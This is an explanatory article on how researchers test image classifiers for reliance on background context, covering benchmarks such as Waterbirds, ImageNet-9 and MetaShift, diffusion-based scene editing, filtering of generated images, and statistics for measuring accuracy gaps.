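# Testing image classifiers for spurious correlations with generated scenes

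## What is a spurious correlation in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a computer model that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". It learns which visual properties go with each label from many correctly labeled photographs. Some of these properties are features of the animal, but others are features of the places where people photograph it, such as grass for dogs and sofas for cats. A spurious correlation is a statistical link, in the training photographs, between a label and a property that does not make the label correct, such as the link between "dog" and grass. A classifier that relies on this link can be right nearly all the time and still label a cat "dog" because the cat is on a lawn.

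Researchers can now use text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, to generate a picture of a cat on a lawn and check how the classifier labels it. Before such models existed, researchers had to find, cut up or stage photographs to run the same kind of test. Most of the vocabulary and several of the difficulties come from that earlier work.

### Training and testing

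During training, the classifier takes in each photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each label. A formula called the loss measures the mismatch between those scores and the correct label as a single number, which is large when the classifier is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. An optimisation procedure then makes many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average loss, going through the whole collection of photographs repeatedly. The only information this procedure has about what a dog is comes from the photographs and the labels paired with them.

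Developers usually shuffle the collection of photographs randomly before training and set part of it aside as a test set. This helps them detect memorisation, because a classifier that has only stored its training photographs will do badly on new ones. It doesn't help them detect reliance on patterns that the training and test photographs share. If 95% of the dogs in the collection are outdoors, about 95% of the dogs in the test set will be outdoors too.

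In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three rules also work on new pictures from the same source, so a high score on those pictures doesn't show which one the network uses. When the researchers broke the link between position and label, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned location. A convolutional network, long the standard kind for image work, could not have learned the location rule, so the rule a network learns depends on the model as well as the data.

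A spurious feature accompanies a label without making it correct, as grass does in photos of dogs. A core feature is a visual property of the labelled object itself, such as the shape of a dog's muzzle. Geirhos and colleagues use the term shortcut for a decision rule that uses a spurious feature and works only while the correlation holds. The context is everything in the image other than the labelled object, including the background, nearby things and lighting. A distribution shift is any difference between the images a model learned from and the images it is tested or used on. Giving indoor photos of dogs to a model that learned from outdoor ones is a small shift.

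A spurious correlation can still be useful. People use context too, and when a photograph is too blurred to show the animal clearly, the sofa underneath it is reasonable evidence for a cat. The objection to a shortcut applies only when the classifier relies on the sofa even though the animal is clearly visible.

### An invented example

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of dogs, 95% of them taken outdoors, and 1,000 photographs of cats, 95% of them taken indoors. (Researchers have built a real dataset like this from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by context.) Now suppose a classifier labels every outdoor photograph "dog" and every indoor photograph "cat", regardless of which animal it shows.

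A group is all the images that share one label and one context, so two labels and two contexts make four groups. The table shows how many photographs are in each group for three possible test sets.

| Group | Same mix as in training | Balanced contexts | Reversed contexts | Is the rule right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs outdoors | 950 | 500 | 50 | always |
| Dogs indoors | 50 | 500 | 950 | never |
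| Cats indoors | 950 | 500 | 50 | always |
| Cats outdoors | 50 | 500 | 950 | never |
| **Accuracy of the rule** | **95%** | **50%** | **5%** | |

The classifier is the same in all three columns. Only the mix of photographs differs. If $w_g$ is the share of test images that fall in group $g$, and $a_g$ is the classifier's accuracy on that group, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\,a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g .$$

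The average depends on the weights $w_g$, which the test set's creators chose, perhaps without realizing it. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, doesn't use these weights. For the outdoors rule, it is 0% in every column.

A second invented classifier relies on the muzzle and gets 90% right in every group, so it scores 90% on all three test sets. Most developers would have only the first test set, where the muzzle classifier scores five points lower than the outdoors rule. A developer who chose between them by that score would pick the outdoors rule, which cannot recognise a dog.

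Real classifiers rarely rely on a single cue, so their accuracy on the rare groups is usually between zero and their accuracy on the common ones.

Training tends to produce something close to the outdoors rule because grass fills much of an outdoor photograph, and its colour and texture look about the same from one picture to the next. A muzzle may take up only a small patch, and its appearance changes with the breed, the angle and the shadow across it. Early in training, the adjustments that reduce the loss fastest are therefore the ones that help the model detect grass. Once it can do that, it classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 invented photographs correctly, and only the remaining 100 still produce a large loss that could push it towards muzzles. A model with enough parameters can also reduce the loss on those 100 by memorising them. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcut learning partly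 to the standard loss function for classification, under which a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. It is harder to explain why shortcuts persist in larger models trained on more data.

### Tests before text-to-image models

The most famous example of a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual telling, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network correctly classifies all the photographs held back for testing (often said to number 100, half with tanks), but fails on a new batch. Someone then notices that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a day with different weather from those without, and that the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

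*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects decades of retellings, traces none of them to a primary source. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and the weather in the tank photos, which was sunny in the version the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992 and cloudy in several later ones. The story probably grew out of an audience question. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that at a talk about half a century earlier he had suggested that a tank-detecting network might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The essay links his question to a project of the early 1960s whose image processing removed overall brightness. If that was the project, his objection may not have applied.

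The story accurately describes what a same-source test misses, but it has no value as evidence. The often-cited classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow is only slightly better evidence because, as the essay points out, its makers deliberately trained it badly in 2016 to find out whether people would notice. The essay argues that such bias is real but that the legend exaggerates it. One of its examples is a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros, in which a car classifier lost a lot of accuracy but its output was still far from random. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, to a rival collection.

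Better evidence came from camera traps, which are wildlife cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera stays in one place, so every animal it photographs appears against nearly the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied 20 camera sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten of the sites, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at those ten and on photographs from nine sites it had never seen. The region and its species were the same, but the error rate rose from 19.06% at the familiar sites to 41.04% at the new ones.

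More photographs from the same places hardly helped. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, going from a quarter of the training images to all of them raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Cropping lowered the error everywhere, but the error still more than doubled between familiar and new sites, from 8.14% to 19.56%, so the wider background cannot be the whole explanation. A new site also brings different lighting, a different angle on the animal, and often a different camera. The main limit of the method is that these all change together, because no one can photograph the same bobcat in the same pose at a second site. The data are also slow to gather, since biologists visit the cameras monthly and experts sort the pictures by hand. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the dataset, pairing it with photographs from the Serengeti to test classifiers across continents.

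Beery and colleagues also printed a small illustration that many later writers have reused. A commercial labelling service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on a pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. A handful of pictures is too few to measure the effect, but these show the dog-and-grass problem in its simplest form.

Pasting an object onto a new background changes the background without changing the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used this method to build a test called ImageNet-9. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the object in each photograph with segmentation software and pasted it onto the background of another. In one test set, the new background came from a photograph of the same class. In the other, it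 came from a class picked at random. Both sets have cut-and-paste artifacts, so the difference in accuracy between them is a fair estimate of how much the background contributes. The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained on only the nine classes. Models with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs tended to lose less.

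In the same paper, a search for worst-case backgrounds found, for 87.5% of cut-out objects, at least one background that made the model answer with the background's class. This shows that the model can be fooled, but the 6-to-22-point range is a better guide to how often an ordinary scene would mislead it.

Cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. For the models trained on all of ImageNet, moving an object from its original photograph to another background of the same class lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 points. In each of the five models, this drop was larger than the further drop from using a random background. Rough edges, leftover traces of the old scene, and objects at an odd height or scale probably account for some of it. Comparing the two pasted sets cancels out much of this effect, but the pictures are still clearly not ones a camera would take. Xiao and colleagues considered using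 a trained model to fill the gap in images from which they had removed the object, but decided against it because such a model might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. This was an early example of a concern that applies to every image generator. Cut-outs are still used as a control. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places them on plain black, plain white or random noise to measure recognition from the object alone.

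ImageNet-9 measures whatever correlation ImageNet contains, whereas the researchers who built Waterbirds set the correlation themselves. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs, labelled each one "waterbird" or "landbird" by species, and pasted it onto an ocean, a lake or one of two kinds of forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, the same proportions as in the invented dog-and-cat collection. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on water and land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group.

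Those two numbers are compatible because the researchers weighted the average by group sizes in the skewed training set, where the smallest group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 images. Even a 40% error rate in that group lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. The network also labelled every training image correctly, including the exceptions, so it fitted the waterbirds on land in the training set without learning a rule that held for new ones, which looks a lot like memorisation.

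Waterbirds is easy to make and exact, but narrow. It has two labels, four kinds of scenery, and one spurious feature that the researchers chose in advance. A classifier could do well on it and still depend on a spurious feature that the dataset doesn't test. Researchers still use it, though. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on it and also gives results for a version with corrected labels. Some apparent classifier errors on a small benchmark may come from wrong labels.

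The remaining option was to take new photographs to order. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), 5,982 paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned each worker a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a rotation for the object and one of three viewpoints, so a chair was as likely to appear on its side in a washroom as upright in a living room. On the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40–45% worse on these photographs than on ImageNet's own test images. That drop combines the effects of room, rotation and viewpoint, so it does not measure the effect of an unfamiliar background alone.

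ObjectNet's images are as realistic as possible because they show real objects in real rooms, but they were expensive to collect. Workers took 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. Many of the rejected photographs were pictures of a screen, taken by workers who did not own the object. At the paper's average of a minute and a half per object and ten dollars an hour, the wages alone come to about $24,000. The scenes cover only four kinds of room, and the objects had to be things that a worker could pick up, turn over and prop in place. That excluded beds, anything fixed to a wall, and anything alive, including dogs and cats.

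## How can the scene be changed while the label stays the same?

A text-to-image model can draw a cat on a lawn, in snow or on a kitchen table, but it may not be the same cat in each picture. Methods for building these tests differ mainly in how much of the picture they keep fixed while changing the scene.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most generators in these tests are diffusion models. To train one, developers add varying amounts of random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, and subtracts part of that estimate. Repeating this a few dozen times produces a clean picture. Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, does all this on a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end.

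The prompt steers every step. The network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and another with blank text, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}}), \qquad s > 1 .$$

A larger $s$ ties the picture more closely to the prompt. The starting noise determines many details the prompt leaves open, such as the breed, the pose and the distance from the camera, so 200 draws of noise give 200 different dogs on a beach. Changing one word of the prompt can also change the whole picture, as Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) point out in *LANCE*, a method for testing classifiers with edited photographs. A tester who replaces "beach" with "sofa" may get a different dog as well as a different background.

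| Way of making the test images | What it holds fixed | What can change along with the scene |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures from a prompt | The rest of the prompt's wording | Breed, pose, size, framing |
| New pictures from a learned "word" for the class | The class's usual look in the dataset | The individual animal, pose, size, framing |
| A photograph regenerated from an edited caption | Most of the photograph's layout | Any detail the generator associates with the edited words |
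| A photograph with a repainted background | The object's own pixels | Anything outside the object's outline |

### New pictures from prompts

The easiest test uses a grid of prompts of the form "a photo of a [class] [context]". Two animal labels and ten contexts make 20 prompts, and the tester generates a few hundred pictures from each. No two pictures show the same animal, so the tester can only compare averages across contexts. Breed and pose don't bias this comparison if every context has the same mix of them, but the mix may well differ. If the generator tends to draw retrievers on beaches and lapdogs on sofas, any difference in the classifier's results between the two contexts is partly due to breed.

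Unusual scenes are the most informative, but generators are least reliable at producing them because generators learn from photographs with the same correlations. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested recent generators, including FLUX.2-dev, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, on counterfactual prompts. Generators that did better on ordinary prompts weren't always ahead by as much on counterfactual ones. The paper attributes this to "prior lock-in", meaning that strong associations from training interfere. Scores were also lower when the prompt didn't state the expected result. A prompt for an unusual scene should therefore describe it explicitly, and someone still has to check that the image shows it.

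Prompting with the class name can also produce the wrong kind of object, because the generator's typical "dog" may look unlike any dog in a dataset that contains only certain breeds. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) found such mismatches between ImageNet and Stable Diffusion, for example in the subspecies of wolf and the columns of arch bridges. They addressed the problem with textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for a class from the dataset's own images.

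Before a generator removes any noise, it converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Textual inversion adds an invented word $S_*$ to the vocabulary and searches for a vector $v$ to go with it. The researchers freeze the generator, pair the dataset's images of one class with prompts such as "a photo of a $S_*$", add noise $\epsilon$ to the images as in ordinary training, and adjust only $v$:

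$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, v)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_t$ is an image at noise level $t$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the frozen network's estimate of the noise, given a prompt that contains the new word. Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 adjustments for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They call the result ImageNet\*. A prompt such as "a photo of a $S_{\text{dog}}$ on the beach" then gives a dog of the kind ImageNet contains, in a scene of the tester's choice. They also learned words for the breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of cat and dog photographs, although they present only sample pictures for that dataset.

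The learned word can capture more than the object. Plates in ImageNet usually hold food, while those generated by Stable Diffusion are nearly always empty, and using the learned word for "plate" put food back on them. This was intended, because the test images should match the dataset in everything except the chosen change. But it could interfere with a test of context, since a word learned from dogs photographed mostly outdoors could bring some of the lawn into a picture of a living room.

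### Editing a photograph through its caption

Editing a real photograph gives a closer comparison, since the classifier then labels two versions of one image. LANCE automates this in five steps:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective, or the kind of picture (a photo becomes a painting, for instance). Prabhu and colleagues trained it on about 600 examples that they had collected from GPT-3.5. A filter drops edits whose new words are too close in meaning to the label, and edits that barely change the meaning of the caption.
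3. Stable Diffusion produces the edited image. The program first runs the diffusion process backwards to find noise that leads to the original photograph, and adjusts the blank-text vector until the forward run reproduces the photograph closely. It then runs forward again with the new caption. For part of that run it copies the attention maps of the original, which record how regions of the picture relate to each other and to the words. More copying preserves more of the layout, but a new background needs less copying.
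4. A second filter uses CLIP, a model that matches images to captions by turning both into vectors. It checks that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption.
5. The classifier labels the original and the edited image, and the tester compares its accuracy and its confidence in the correct label.

The main quantity in the fourth step is a cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

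$$\cos\big(E_I(x') - E_I(x),\; E_T(c') - E_T(c)\big).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the original and edited images, $c$ and $c'$ are their captions, and $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's vectors for images and text. The edited image must also match the new caption better than the old one.

Prabhu and colleagues applied the method to 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context, and obtained 781 edited images. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers in per cent. CLIP is included because it can also classify pictures by matching them to class names.

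| Classifier | Original photographs | Regenerated without an edit | Random word replaced | One chosen aspect edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

The regenerated column shows that passing a photograph through the generator barely lowers accuracy, but editing the photograph could still do damage of its own. The random-word column is a better control for that. The random edits scored 51.6 on FID, a standard measure of how far a set of pictures departs from real ones (lower is closer). The chosen edits scored 55.4, and plain regeneration scored 13.6. The two edited sets were about equally far from real photographs, yet every classifier did 2 to 5 points worse on the chosen edits. The content of the edits therefore seems to affect accuracy, beyond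 any damage from editing itself.

The drop from the original photographs is harder to interpret. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. That is good for an automatic pipeline, but the drops are only 4 to 8 points. If 5% of the edited images no longer show the labelled object, they could account for much of the smaller drops. For the class "space bar", one edit turned a typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar. Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much, but a sample of 50 images is too small to be sure.

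Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence most, and changes in the kind of picture had the second-largest effect. The judges gave background edits the lowest score for making the requested change, 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region.

The best-known example from LANCE concerns dog sleds. ResNet-50 gave "dog sled" a confidence of 53% for a photograph of huskies pulling a sled. After an edit replaced the huskies with schnauzers, its top answer was "standard schnauzer" at 80%, and "dog sled" was no longer among the top five. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs. But breeds that do pull sleds had a similar effect. Changing the dogs to malamutes lowered the confidence in "dog sled" from 53% to 6% in one picture, and changing them to Samoyeds lowered it from 81% to 1% in another.

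These results suggest that the classifier partly recognises dog sleds by their huskies, but ImageNet also has separate labels for schnauzers, malamutes and Samoyeds. A picture of schnauzers pulling a sled therefore fits two labels, and the classifier has to split its confidence between them. The seat-belt example is less ambiguous. Moving the passenger from a car to a bus changed the confidence in "seat belt" by 31 points on average. In one picture it fell from 96% to 20%, and the next most likely label was "hair spray", which is unrelated to buses.

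Newer editors take a written instruction directly, so they no longer need a caption. *SABRE* (2026) tests vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text. It generates a base picture from one prompt, then edits it with a second prompt that specifies what to change and what to keep. A real photograph can replace the generated base picture.

### Repainting around the object

A tester can also keep the generator from changing the object at all. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) does this to make training images, and the same steps work for a test. Grounding DINO, a detector, takes the class name and draws a box around the object. SAM, a segmentation model, turns the box into a mask of the object's pixels. The program inverts the mask to cover everything else. FLUX.1-Fill,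 a generator that fills in masked regions, then paints a lake or a forest there.

*ObjectCompose* (2024) similarly uses a mask and a prompt to test vision models, and can also search for backgrounds that make a classifier fail. According to *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, some pipelines widen and smooth the mask before painting. Without smoothing, the object's outline may remain visible.

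Another way to change the scene is to mask the object and have a generator paint a new background around it. This method succeeds the cut-and-paste images of ImageNet-9 and has the advantage that the generator can fit the scene to the object, for example by putting a floor under a dog's paws and a shadow beside them. It cannot alter the dog, so a dog photographed in noon sun keeps its sunlit coat in a candlelit kitchen, and a dog curled up on a cushion stays curled up on a ski slope. The mask also has to be accurate. If it is too loose, a rim of grass remains around the fur, and grass may be the cue that the test should remove. LANCE regenerates the whole picture, so the light on the animal can match the new scene, but the animal may change too.

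### Checking the pictures

All these methods sometimes fail to produce the intended object or scene, so testers filter the images before giving them to the classifier. For ImageNet\*, Vendrow and colleagues compared each image's CLIP vector with those of two short captions, "a photo of a [class]" and "a photo [context]", and kept the image only if both similarities passed a threshold.

They set the two thresholds differently. For the object, they measured the similarity between the class caption and ImageNet's real validation photographs of that class, and used the 20th percentile as the threshold, so a fifth of the real photographs would fail. For the context, they had no real photographs to calibrate on, so they looked at small samples of generated pictures at a series of similarity levels and chose the lowest level at which every sampled picture showed the context.

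The share of pictures that survived varied widely:

| Prompt | Share kept |
|---|---|
| No added context | 92.6% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the snow | 73.2% |
| On the beach | 62.9% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| As embroidery | 33.0% |
| With a person | 29.9% |

Generated pictures without an added context passed the object check more often than real photographs would (92.6% against 80%), which suggests that they are unusually typical examples of their class. The filter removed about two thirds of the pictures for the people and embroidery prompts, so failure rates for those prompts describe only the third that CLIP easily recognised. If CLIP itself relies on context, it will tend to reject a correct picture of a dog in an unusual place, and the test will lose some of its most useful pictures.

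CLIP can also let bad pictures through. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network to propose edits that a CLIP filter had to approve. The network learned to paint over the object, and CLIP still accepted 79–92% of those edits. This is close to a worst case, because the training rewarded edits that CLIP accepted. In a more ordinary test, Alavi had a generator replace backgrounds and a vision-language model check the results. On benchmarks with known object masks, the edits damaged the object at most 0.3% of the time, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. When an edit leaves the old scene in place, the classifier's answer usually stays the same. If only a third of the edits take effect, a true gap of 17 points will look like one of about 6.

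Another check is to locate the changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) compares the colour, edges and local structure of the original and edited images to verify that the changes lie mostly inside the region the edit was meant to affect. For a background test, the same comparison would have to show changes everywhere except on the animal.

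People still need to look at the pictures. Vendrow and colleagues showed crowd workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image with a given object or a given context. Five workers judged each grid, with real ImageNet photographs mixed in as a control. Workers found both the object and the context more often in ImageNet\* pictures than in Bing search results, and more often after the CLIP filter than before it. CLIP filtering thus helps on average, although it is unreliable for some individual pictures.

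### Counting the failures

The basic measure is the failure rate in one context, which is the share of its pictures that the classifier mislabels. This rate is hard to interpret alone because generated pictures may be harder or easier to classify than photographs, whatever the scene. Testers therefore subtract the failure rate in a baseline context, ideally one generated in the same way. Vendrow and colleagues used pictures from the prompt with no added context as their baseline, and compared only classes in which at least five pictures passed the filter.

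Suppose a tester generates 200 pictures of cats indoors and 200 of cats on lawns. A dog-versus-cat classifier gets 98% of the first set right and 81% of the second. It makes 4 errors indoors and 38 on lawns, so the failure rates are 2% and 19% and the gap is 17 points. Another 200 draws of noise would give slightly different counts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this uncertainty. He wrote them for tests of language models, but the arithmetic carries over. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ images in each context, the standard error of the gap is

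$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{200} + \frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{200}} \approx 0.029 .$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or 5.8 points here, so the gap lies roughly between 11 and 23 points. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many images. The formula becomes unreliable when errors are very rare. With no errors, it gives an uncertainty of zero, although a classifier that fails 1.5% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 200 images right.

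The same calculation can also check published results. LANCE reports a 5.8-point drop for ResNet-50 with about 750 images on each side of the comparison, so the interval is plus or minus a little over 4 points if the images are independent.

Editing produces pairs, and pairs allow a sharper comparison. Some cats are hard to recognise anywhere, because they are small in the frame or half hidden. In two separate sets of pictures, one set may by chance contain more of these cats, and the gap shifts. When both sets contain the same cats, a cat that fails in both versions has no effect on the gap. Only the flips matter, meaning the pairs in which the classifier's answer changes. If a share $b$ of the pairs goes from right to wrong and a share $c$ from wrong to right, then in a two-label test

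$$\text{gap} = b - c, \qquad \text{flip share} = b + c, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

How much pairing narrows the interval depends on how many cats the classifier gets wrong in both versions. In the example above, it gets only four cats wrong indoors, so pairing can help very little. Even if it also gets all four wrong on the lawn, the interval only narrows from 5.8 points to 5.2.

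Suppose the classifier gets 70% right indoors and 60% on lawns. With 200 separate images per context, the gap is 10 points with an interval of 9.3 points either side, which barely excludes zero. With 200 pairs, of which 24 are classified correctly only indoors and 4 only on the lawn, the interval shrinks to 5 points either side. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about 350 separate images per context, but only about 100 pairs, according to Miller's sample-size formula. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general rule, since it takes no extra work once the same items are in both sets.

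The flip share can also show effects of the background that don't appear in the gap. If a new background turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the gap is zero even though the background changed 20% of the answers.

Edits of the same photograph are not independent of each other, because an awkward photograph tends to produce awkward edits. Miller found the same problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where correcting for it made the standard error about three times as large. A tester with ten edits of each of 20 photographs has closer to 20 independent observations than 200.

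A test based on flips can also miss a dependence entirely. Alavi trained cat-versus-dog classifiers on small photographs to which he had added eight artificial cues, such as a coloured border or a patch in one corner. Randomizing one cue at a time rarely flipped an answer, because the other seven still indicated the old label. In three of five training runs, the flip test found none of the eight cues, while a test based on how far the classifier's scores moved found all of them.

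## What does the dog-versus-cat case show?

People rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a dog or a cat, so when a classifier gets one wrong, the reason is seldom that the animal is ambiguous. Both animals also live in the same houses and gardens. Several research groups have used this pair of labels to study how context affects classifiers, first with real photographs and later with generated ones.

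### Real photographs sorted by context

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) built its tests from Visual Genome, an existing collection of about 113,000 photographs in which annotators had tagged the visible objects. All the cat photographs tagged with a sink form one set, "cat with sink", and those tagged with a fence form another. MetaShift has 12,868 such sets, covering 410 classes. A tag records only that the object is somewhere in the picture, so a "dog with shelf" may be lying on the floor of a room that has a bookcase.

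Liang and Zou also wanted to say how different two contexts are. They measured how many photographs two sets share, relative to the smaller set:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)} .$$

If 60 of 100 cat pictures with a faucet also contain a sink, and the sink set is larger, the overlap is 0.6. An algorithm then gives every set a position so that sets with a large overlap lie close together, and the distance between two sets is measured in a straight line. This distance reflects which objects appear together, not what the pictures look like.

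In the main experiment, the training cats always came with sofas or beds, while the training dogs came from one of four pairs of contexts. Each run used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, with 400 training photographs and the same 129 test photographs of dogs with shelves. Liang and Zou also ran a version with eight more animals, such as horses and sheep, and again varied only the dog photographs.

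| Training dogs appear with | Distance from dogs with shelves | Shelf dogs labelled correctly, two labels | Shelf dogs labelled correctly, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets, beds | 0.44 | 84.4% | 76.2% |
| Bags, boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Benches, bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% | 44.8% |
| Boats, surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% | 26.5% |

The test contains no cats, so in the two-label figures, always answering "dog" would score 100% and flipping a coin would score about 50%. The classifier scored 24%, labelling about 98 of the 129 dogs "cat". Because this is well below 50%, it is much more likely that the classifier was using the inside of a house as evidence for a cat than that it was simply unable to recognise dogs.

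As the distance between the training dogs and the test dogs grows down the table, context also becomes a better predictor of the label in training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. When the training dogs come with cabinets and beds, both animals appear with beds, so a bed is no evidence for either label. When the dogs come with boats and surfboards, almost any sign of a room separates the cats from the dogs. The dogs themselves probably differ too, since a dog on a surfboard is likely to be wet and far from the camera.

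Liang and Zou tried four training methods designed to withstand such shifts. When the training images showed dogs with boats and surfboards, the best method reached 34% accuracy, and no method was best in every case.

Later researchers reuse the bench-and-bike version with cats added to the test. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, give the number of photographs in each set:

| Context | Cats | Dogs |
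|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 231 for training | none |
| Bed | 380 for training | none |
| Bench | none | 145 for training |
| Bike | none | 367 for training |
| Shelf | 34 for validation, 201 for testing | 47 for validation, 259 for testing |

With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a deeper network of the same family) labelled 75.65% of the test photographs correctly, and 64.1% for the animal it did worse on. That animal was almost certainly the dog, because getting 166 of the 259 dogs and 182 of the 201 cats right would give exactly the published figures, whereas the closest possible score for cats is 64.2%. So the network recognised about 64% of the dogs near shelves and 91% of the cats, which again suggests that it used indoor furniture as evidence of a cat.

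This result for dogs is much better than the 36% that Liang and Zou found with the same pairs of training contexts. The newer classifier used a deeper network, was trained on 1,123 photographs instead of 400, and was tested on a different selection of photographs. Any of these differences could account for the improvement, so we can't treat either number as the effect of benches and bikes.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns visual features into a label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.1% to 77.2%, but average accuracy rose only from 75.65% to 77.4%. If dogs were the worse group before, their accuracy rose from 64% to about 77% while accuracy on cats fell from 91% to about 77%. The mean of the two animals' accuracies hardly changed. Retraining removed a tendency to answer "cat" near shelves, but it didn't make the classifier better at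 telling the animals apart.

The procedure also used photographs with the same setting as the test. It adjusts the last layer to do better on the validation photographs with the highest loss, up to 64 for each animal. The validation set has only 34 cats and 47 dogs, so the procedure uses all of them, and they all show shelves. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the procedure would work for dogs in some other unfamiliar place.

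In both of these experiments, the two animals' contexts barely overlap in the training data. Most real collections contain a few exceptions, as did the invented one with 95% of its dogs outdoors. Liang and Zou built a second kind of test for this case, with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and varied the share of exceptions. They ran it with 1,700 training photographs from Visual Genome, and again with 3,000 from COCO, another collection with labelled objects. For COCO, they counted photographs as indoor if they contained furniture, appliances, electronics or similar things, and as outdoor if they contained vehicles, sports equipment or street objects. They used balanced test sets.

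| Share of exceptions in training | Visual Genome: average | Visual Genome: worst group | COCO: average | COCO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (COCO: 13%) | 84.0% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| 6% (COCO: 7%) | 82.3% | 70.1% | 82.1% | 69.8% |
| 1% | 75.9% | 56.2% | 73.9% | 45.2% |

Halving the exceptions from 12% to 6% lowers accuracy on the worst group very little. Going down to 1%, which leaves 17 exceptions in the Visual Genome version and 30 in the COCO version, lowers it a lot. Even then, it stays far above the 0% that a pure indoor-outdoor rule would give, so these classifiers use the animal as well as the scene. They probably did better because they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and because the software that Liang and Zou used shows rare groups more often during training than their share of the data.

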